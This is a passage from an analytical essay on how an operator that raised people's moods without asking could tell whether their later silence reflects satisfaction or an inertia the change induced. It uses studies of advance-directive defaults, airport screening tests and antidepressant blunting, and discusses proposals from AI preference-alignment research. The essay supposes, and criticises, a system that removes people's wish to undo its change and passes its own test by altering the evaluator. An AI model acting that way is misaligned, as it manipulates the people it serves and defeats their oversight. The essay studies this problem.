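The fifth limit offers the most protection. Kanwal and Tran insist that preserving people's options in the outside world isn't enough, and that a system unsure of what people want must also avoid narrowing their ability to reconsider. The mood system would satisfy a literal reading of the limit, since Carla has a working button, but on their reading it breaks the limit as soon as it removes her wish to go back, whatever she says afterwards. They don't give a way of measuring the ability to reconsider, and they present the proposal as a starting point. They also admit that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where people's existing preferences involve harm, as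 in addiction.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue against treating preferences as the target at all. In their view, people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so a ranking of outcomes leaves out much of what matters. It is also unclear what matching a person's preferences means once they change. They propose that an AI system instead meet standards that suit its role. For a system with a narrow task, these come from the task. For a general assistant, they come from the ideal of a good assistant, and everyone with a stake should negotiate and agree on them.

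Doctors already work partly in this way. Denys saw his job as treating his patient's compulsions, so he switched off the electrode setting she loved, and Synofzik refused to raise his patient's voltage. Neither thought the patient's present wish settled the question or tried to calculate which of the patient's possible selves should take priority. A system that met a similar standard would have asked the 1,000 people first, and so would not have needed to interpret their silence afterwards.

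Role standards can be paternalistic, and people will disagree about them. Someone who thinks Denys's patient was entitled to her happiness will think his standard was wrong, and the idea of a good assistant doesn't settle the argument. It also matters who negotiates the standards and when. If the operator asked the 970 to agree on rules for changing moods, Carla would vote for rules that allowed what happened to her, and her vote would have the same defect as her survey answer. People whose moods no system had yet altered could vote on the rules without that problem.

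## Which signals can tell satisfaction from inertia?

The operator raised 1,000 people's moods without asking them first, so it has to work out afterwards why 970 of them didn't use the undo button. Satisfaction, ordinary inertia and induced inertia should produce different responses to at least some other tests. The operator can send reminders to people picked at random, make the button easier to use, or require everyone to choose between the two moods. With people's advance consent, it can make small changes that they dislike and count how many they reverse. If it prepared for this, it can return to criteria that people wrote down before the intervention, or compare them with a group whose moods it left alone. It can also ask their friends and relatives, and check whether people still reverse other things and can state the case for going back.

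Induced inertia can be broad, weakening a person's readiness to reverse anything, or narrow, like Carla's, removing only the wish to reverse the intervention itself.

| Signal | If she is satisfied | If she has ordinary inertia | If she has induced inertia | How the intervention could corrupt the signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random reminder, easier undo | She doesn't press | She often presses if she dislikes the mood | She doesn't press | It makes her indifferent to the reminder |
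| Required fresh choice | She keeps the mood | She often goes back | She keeps the mood | It shapes her answer |
| Planted changes | She reverses as many as before | She reverses few, as before | Broad: fewer than before. Narrow: as many as before | It makes small annoyances bother her less |
| Criteria written beforehand | The new mood meets them | It may fail them, but she hasn't checked | It fails them and she doesn't mind | She reinterprets them when she marks herself |
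| Untreated comparison group | Treated people approve more, for reasons that also persuade others | Both groups are equally passive | Treated people are more passive, or only they have lost their objections | Treated people win over the untreated |
| Reports from people who know her | She complains as readily as ever and is glad of the change | She never got round to things before either | She has stopped minding what she used to mind | Friends enjoy her new mood, or the system has changed them too |
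| Reversing other things and stating the case against | She does both and can answer the case | She can state the case but reverses little | Broad: she reverses little. Narrow: she does both, but the case doesn't move her | She can recite reasons that no longer matter to her |

### Patients who could change their answers

Suppose the operator writes to a random 485 of the 970 people, and 45 of them press undo within a month, compared with 5 of the 485 who got no letter. The group without a letter shows how many would have pressed anyway, so the letter caused about 40 presses, and writing to everyone would have caused about 80. But if hardly anyone responds to the letter, the operator can't conclude that everyone is satisfied.

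In 2013, Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues tried something similar with a much more serious decision (*Default Options In Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals*). An advance directive is a form on which a patient says what care she wants if she becomes too ill to decide. The researchers gave real directives to 132 outpatients in Philadelphia with incurable chest diseases. Each patient was randomly assigned a form with comfort already ticked as the goal of care, one with a longer life ticked, or one with nothing ticked.

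Among patients who completed the form, 77% chose comfort when it was the default, 61% when there was no default, and 43% when the default was extending life. An investigator then phoned the 95 patients who had returned their forms, explained how the forms differed, read back their choices and asked whether they wanted to change anything. Only two reconsidered. One changed only the person who would make decisions for him, and the other never sent back a new form.

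About 98% of these patients kept their choices after a phone reminder, but this is weak evidence that they endorsed them. The groups' choices differed by 34 percentage points, so about a third of patients would have chosen differently on a different form, and would probably have kept that choice after the reminder too. Satisfaction ratings didn't reveal the form's influence either, since two months later average satisfaction with the planning was above 4.5 out of 5 in all three groups. Halpern and colleagues think many patients had no deep-seated preference and were content for the form to guide them.

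Each group completed only about 30 forms, and over a quarter of the patients never returned one. Undoing a choice also took more effort than saying so on the phone, because a valid directive had to be signed by two witnesses or a notary. But the default effect is unlikely to be due to chance. In *Structuring healthcare advance directives*, a study of Chinese cancer patients, 66% kept a default of prolonging life, while 37.2% chose that goal on a form with no default.

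Requiring people to choose afresh removes more of the ordinary inertia. In *Warning*, Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015) had Carnegie Mellon alumni and New York Times readers fill in a hypothetical directive online, again with either comfort or a longer life already ticked. Some participants learned only afterwards that the form had a default and that other people had the opposite one. They then filled in a second form with nothing ticked.

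Across five treatments, such as feeding tubes and ventilators, 46.9% of answers on the first form favoured comfort when comfort was the default, compared with 30.2% when a longer life was the default. On the second form, the figures were 47.3% and 36.3%, so choosing again closed only about a third of the gap. Because everyone had to answer again, forgetting can't explain the remaining 11 points, and effort can't explain much of them. People may have formed a view while filling in the first form, or wanted to be consistent with what they had said minutes earlier.

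The same participants also chose an overall goal for their care, and both times more than 75% chose comfort, whichever default they had. These were highly educated people answering a hypothetical question, and Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that they had firmer views than Halpern's patients. If people who started in different positions give the same answers, the starting position probably didn't produce them, so the operator should check a fresh choice by putting the same question to people whose moods it never changed.

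### Planting changes that people dislike

Airports already plant test images to find out how much their security officers miss. The officers hardly ever see a real bomb when they inspect X-ray images of bags, so their record with real bombs can't show how many they would overlook. Many airports use software that adds pre-recorded images of bombs, guns and knives to the images of passengers' bags and records how often officers notice them. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, report that officers at one European airport noticed 88% of the added images. Under EU rules, officers who notice too few have to retrain and pass a test before they inspect bags again.

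The mood operator also doesn't know how often people leave a change in place even though they dislike it. Before the intervention, it could ask people for permission to occasionally change something small without telling them, such as the sound of their alarm or the order of their morning news. They would mark on a list which changes they would dislike and strike out any they won't allow. Each change would have an undo button like the one for their mood, and the operator would reverse any changes still in place at the end.

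Suppose the operator raises the moods of 200 people and, a year later, deliberately makes one change that each of them dislikes. Thirty people reverse it and 170 don't, so the silence rate is 85%. The standard error is √(0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 200), or about 2.5 points, so the margin of error is about 5 points and the true rate is probably between 80% and 90%.

If people who dislike their new mood also press undo only 15% of the time, then 200 people dislike it (30 presses ÷ 0.15), and 170 of them are among the 970 who stayed silent. The table shows this estimate at different silence rates, including the rate the operator would have found before the intervention if people had reversed 60% of planted changes.

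| Silence rate on planted changes | People who dislike the mood | People who don't |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 150 | 850 |
| 85% | 200 | 800 |
| 90% | 300 | 700 |
| 40% (before the intervention) | 50 | 950 |

The 30 presses and the 30 reversals are both subject to chance, and allowing for this gives a range of roughly 120 to 320 people who dislike the mood. This is much better than guessing the silence rate, since plausible guesses put the share of endorsers anywhere from none to all. But silence is still weak evidence about any one person, because its likelihood ratio is only 100 ÷ 85, or about 1.18.

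The 800 people who don't dislike the mood don't necessarily endorse it, so 800 is an upper limit on endorsement on this estimate. Ben, for example, is one of the 800 but has no view about his mood. The calculation also assumes that everyone who pressed the button disliked the mood. If one in fifty people who don't dislike it press out of curiosity, only about 77 people dislike it. The operator can check this by asking the 30 people why they pressed.

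### When people reverse less than they used to

Suppose the operator did plant changes with 200 people before the intervention, and they reversed 120, or 60%. A year later, the figure was 15%. The margin of error on that 45-point fall is about 8 points, so chance can't explain it. Ordinary inertia already existed before the intervention, when people left only 40% of the changes in place. Something that happened since then must explain the rise to 85%, and induced inertia is an obvious candidate.

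An operator that used the old rate would also misread the 970. It would divide the 30 presses by 0.60 and conclude that only 50 people disliked their new mood, when the current rate implies 200. The operator therefore needs the later rate to estimate how many people dislike the mood, and must compare it with the earlier rate to find out whether the intervention made people more passive.

The rate may also fall because people get tired of planted changes or have a busier year. An untreated comparison group would reveal this. If that group's rate fell from 60% to 50% over the same year, only about 35 points of the 45-point drop could be attributed to the intervention.

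A better mood could also lower the rate for a harmless reason, since a cheerful woman may leave an ugly alarm sound alone because it no longer bothers her. After the planted change has been in place for a while, the operator can ask some people whether they noticed it and still dislike it. Someone who dislikes it and does nothing has some kind of inertia. For someone who has stopped minding, the operator could try a change that is bad for her in any mood, such as a small weekly charge, refunded later. If she doesn't reverse that either, cheerfulness is a less convincing explanation.

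The airport study suggests that planted changes can be too easy to notice. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 officers rate 600 images containing planted threats, and the officers considered 34% of them unrealistic. In some images, the threat seemed to pass through another object, such as a shoe heel. Others showed a threat where no terrorist would put it, such as a gun on top of a small purse. Unrealistic threats should be easier to spot, so the officers probably notice fewer real threats than the 88% suggests.

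In the same way, people may recognise a planted change as a test and reverse it more often than they would a real change. The true silence rate would then be above 85%, and more than 200 people would dislike their mood. Officers considered 65% of images unrealistic when the software put the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% when it put the threat in a bag. The operator should likewise make planted changes realistic by choosing ones like those that software updates and family members already make.

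Airports also plant images partly because people are worse at spotting things that rarely appear. Planting changes often could therefore make Ben more alert and remind him of the button in his drawer. This would be good for Ben, but the operator would no longer be measuring how people behave without the planted changes.

Comparing rates is more reliable than relying on a single rate. Officers who notice more planted threats also do better on a separate certification test, so Riz à Porta and colleagues consider the hit rate suitable for comparing officers, even though it is probably too high. Similarly, a fall from 60% to 15% is better evidence of induced inertia than 85% is of the true silence rate, provided the planted changes were equally easy to recognise both times.

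### A mood treatment that dulls response

Antidepressants provide the best evidence that a treatment for mood can cause broad induced inertia, but this inertia is hard to measure by asking patients whether they feel dulled. According to *Prevalence of emotional blunting and its association with childhood adverse experiences*, studies using the same questionnaire have found emotional blunting in 25% to 91% of patients, partly because some used a single question and others a cut-off score. De las Cuevas adds that patients may play down blunting or find it hard to put into words. Doctors sometimes mistake it for leftover depression and raise the dose. An operator could make the same mistake by taking people's flat responses as a sign that their mood was still too low.

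A drug's effects are easier to separate from an illness's effects in people who were never ill. Langley, Armand and colleagues (2023), in *Chronic escitalopram in healthy volunteers has specific effects on reinforcement sensitivity*, gave 32 healthy volunteers the common antidepressant escitalopram and 34 others a placebo for an average of 26 days. Neither the volunteers nor the researchers testing them knew who was taking which. The volunteers then did a long series of tests.

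In one test, a volunteer learns by trial and error which option usually brings a reward, until the rewards change and she has to learn again. The researchers fitted a mathematical model to her choices. It estimates how fast she learns from rewards and punishments, and also her reinforcement sensitivity, meaning how strongly what she has learned drives what she does next. For two options, models of this kind take the form

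probability of choosing the better option = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × d))

where d is the difference between the values she has learned for the two options and s is her reinforcement sensitivity. Escitalopram lowered s by an estimated 2.77 (90% interval 0.40 to 5.29). To see what that means, suppose that s was 6 without the drug and d is 0.5. She would pick the better option 95% of the time without the drug and 83% of the time with it, although she has learned exactly the same thing.

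In a different test, volunteers on the drug were also less likely to repeat a choice that had just earned a reward. The drug had no detectable effect on their attention, memory, mental flexibility or ability to hold back a response. Their answers to questionnaires on depression, anxiety, personality and other topics didn't differ either, except on sexual function, which was worse on the drug. So people can respond less to good and bad results while reasoning just as well and reporting almost no change. An operator that only tested whether the 970 could state the case for their old mood might miss this.

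In the first test, simple counts of errors and switches did not differ between the groups, so that result depends on the model. About 53% of the drug group guessed that they were taking the drug, compared with 16% of the placebo group, and this might have affected some volunteers. Langley and colleagues think that is unlikely, because only one specific ability changed. *Computational modelling and neural correlates of reinforcement learning following three-week escitalopram* reports that the drug reduced learning from punishment in a brain-imaging study of 64 healthy volunteers. This kind of learning should lead someone to reverse a bad change. But Langley and colleagues did not find that effect, and the two studies probably share most of their volunteers.

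Nobody in the trial had an unwanted arrangement to undo, so the trial doesn't prove that people on the drug would leave one in place for longer. Researchers could test this by adding planted changes to such a trial, since it already has a placebo group and baseline measurements.

If a treatment does cause broad induced inertia, reducing it for a while may restore the person's ability to object. *Apathy associated with antidepressant drugs*, a review of 50 articles, concludes that the apathy appears to be dose-dependent and reversible. *Sertraline-Induced Apathy Syndrome* describes a woman with panic disorder whose apathy faded quickly when her doctors lowered her dose, while her panic symptoms remained improved. This is a single case with no comparison, but it suggests that an operator could reduce a mood intervention for a few weeks, without removing it entirely, and then require a fresh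 choice. The operator would have to avoid asking too early, because stopping antidepressants can cause withdrawal symptoms, and a person might choose the higher setting just to end similar symptoms.

### What planted changes miss

Carla reverses things as often as before. If the system changes her alarm sound, she changes it back the same morning, and she returns shoes that pinch. The only thing she no longer wants to reverse is her mood, so she responds to planted changes as she always has.

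Suppose that 350 of the 1,000 people would have objected to the new mood, but the intervention removed that objection, and nothing else, in 300 of them. The other 50 still dislike the mood, and 30 of them press undo. The operator plants changes before and after the intervention, and people reverse 60% of them both times. The operator reasonably concludes that nobody has become more passive, divides 30 by 0.60, and estimates that 50 people dislike the mood and 950 don't. But 350 people would have disliked it by the standards they had a year ago. Planting more changes would make the operator more confident in the estimate of 50 without revealing any of the other 300.

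Testing whether people still reverse other things has the same blind spot as planting changes, because it is a less controlled version of that test. Asking Carla to state the case against her mood helps only a little. She will state it well, perhaps better than Anna, and then say that it doesn't bother her. Anna might also say that it doesn't bother her, but because she has weighed the reasons and found them weak. To tell them apart, the operator needs to know what each thought before the change.

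### What people said beforehand, and what others see

Before the intervention, each person could write down what would make her want to undo it. Carla might have written that she would undo it if she stopped ringing her sister on Sundays or no longer cared when she did her job badly. Someone else should check her against the list, because the intervention may change how she reads it. The Sunday calls are a better criterion than "if I stop being myself" because her sister can count them.

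If Carla has stopped ringing and has no wish to go back, that suggests induced inertia but doesn't prove it, since she may now see her sister every Wednesday. People also write poor criteria for things they haven't tried. In the search engine experiment, most people who kept Bing after a paid trial said it was better than they had expected. If they had followed an honest list of criteria written a month earlier, they might have gone back to Google for reasons that turned out to be wrong.

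Friends and relatives can notice a change that the person doesn't mind. The woman who spent her days stimulating her own brain could have stopped at any time, but her relatives persuaded her to get help. But antidepressant apathy often comes on late and is easy to miss, according to the report on the woman with panic disorder, so friends may not notice a slow change. They may also find a cheerful Carla easier to live with and not want the old one back. The operator will learn more from a specific question, such as what Carla last complained about, than from asking whether she seems happy. It should also ask the same people before the intervention, because a friend who says that Ben never gets round to anything may have said the same for twenty years.

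The untreated comparison group helps most with cases like Carla's. Suppose 1,000 people are randomly assigned to each of two groups, and 350 in each group say beforehand that they would undo the mood change. A year later, about 350 untreated people still say so, but only 50 treated people ask to go back when required to choose. The change has therefore removed about 300 objections that would otherwise have remained, though the comparison doesn't show whether those 300 people learned something.

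The operator could then ask the 300 what changed their minds and present their answers to the objectors in the untreated group. For example, if many treated people say they had expected the mood to make them careless and it didn't, the operator can show the objectors the evidence. If the objectors are persuaded, the treated people probably had a good reason for changing their minds. If the evidence persuades only people who already have the new mood, the mood may be why they find it persuasive. Some things can only be learned from experience, so this test could wrongly discredit a person who discovered that she enjoyed mornings. Surveying people within hours of the change, as well as a year later, would help identify such cases.

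### Which combination is enough

Requiring both treated and untreated people to make a fresh choice is enough to counter most ordinary inertia. The untreated group shows how much people's answers depend on the mood they already have. Treated people should be able to try their old mood before answering, because otherwise they might keep the new one out of caution. The operator doesn't need planted changes for this, but they are useful if it can't make everyone choose.

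Detecting broad induced inertia requires planting changes before and after the intervention, with an untreated group to account for other causes. If the operator had planted changes only afterwards, it would have found a silence rate of 85% and known that people rarely reversed changes, but not that the intervention had caused this. If the reversal rate has fallen, the operator should lower the setting until people reverse planted changes about as often as before, and only then ask them to choose.

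To detect narrow induced inertia, the operator needs a record of people's objections from before the change, the untreated group, and a fresh choice that people make after it has restored their old mood for a while. If the objection comes back with the old mood, the operator has good evidence that the new mood was suppressing it. If the change removed the objection permanently, nothing Carla says or does now will reveal it. The operator can still tell from the earlier record and the untreated group that the intervention removed about 300 objections, and can identify whose they were by comparing each person's record with her present answer.

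All of this takes preparation. An operator that kept no records and changed everyone's mood at once can still require people to choose, but it can't rule out induced inertia. It could recruit a new comparison group, though the new people may differ from the original 1,000 in ways it can't check.

### Whose standards

Suppose the operator knows that Carla objected a year ago, that the system removed her objection, and that she learned nothing new in the meantime. She still reverses changes she dislikes, and after two weeks back in her old mood she chooses the new one. A year ago she thought a person ought to feel her losses, but now she thinks peace of mind matters more. She accepts every fact the operator can show her, so more evidence won't settle whether her present mood is good for her. The answer depends on whether the operator judges by her earlier standards or her later ones.

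The earlier standards have a clear advantage because the system had no part in forming them. If the operator judges by the later ones, it can pass its own test by changing the person who does the evaluating, as the system could with Bob. But earlier standards aren't always wiser. De las Cuevas describes how a patient may welcome blunting during an acute illness, when it relieves overwhelming feelings, and find it alienating once she has been well for a long time. Her wishes during the illness would be a bad guide to what she needs when she is well. Similarly, a person who wrote her criteria in the middle of a depression might have set them far too low.

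The two standards also support different decisions. It seems right to use Carla's earlier standards to judge whether the operator did well to change her, and whether the results are a reason to change anyone else. It is much less clear that the operator should use them to take away her new mood, as with anyone who has adapted to a change and is glad of it. Someone who thinks the earlier Carla still has a claim on what happens to her will want to restore the old mood, and someone who thinks only the present Carla can be harmed will leave her as she is, without either being mistaken about the evidence.
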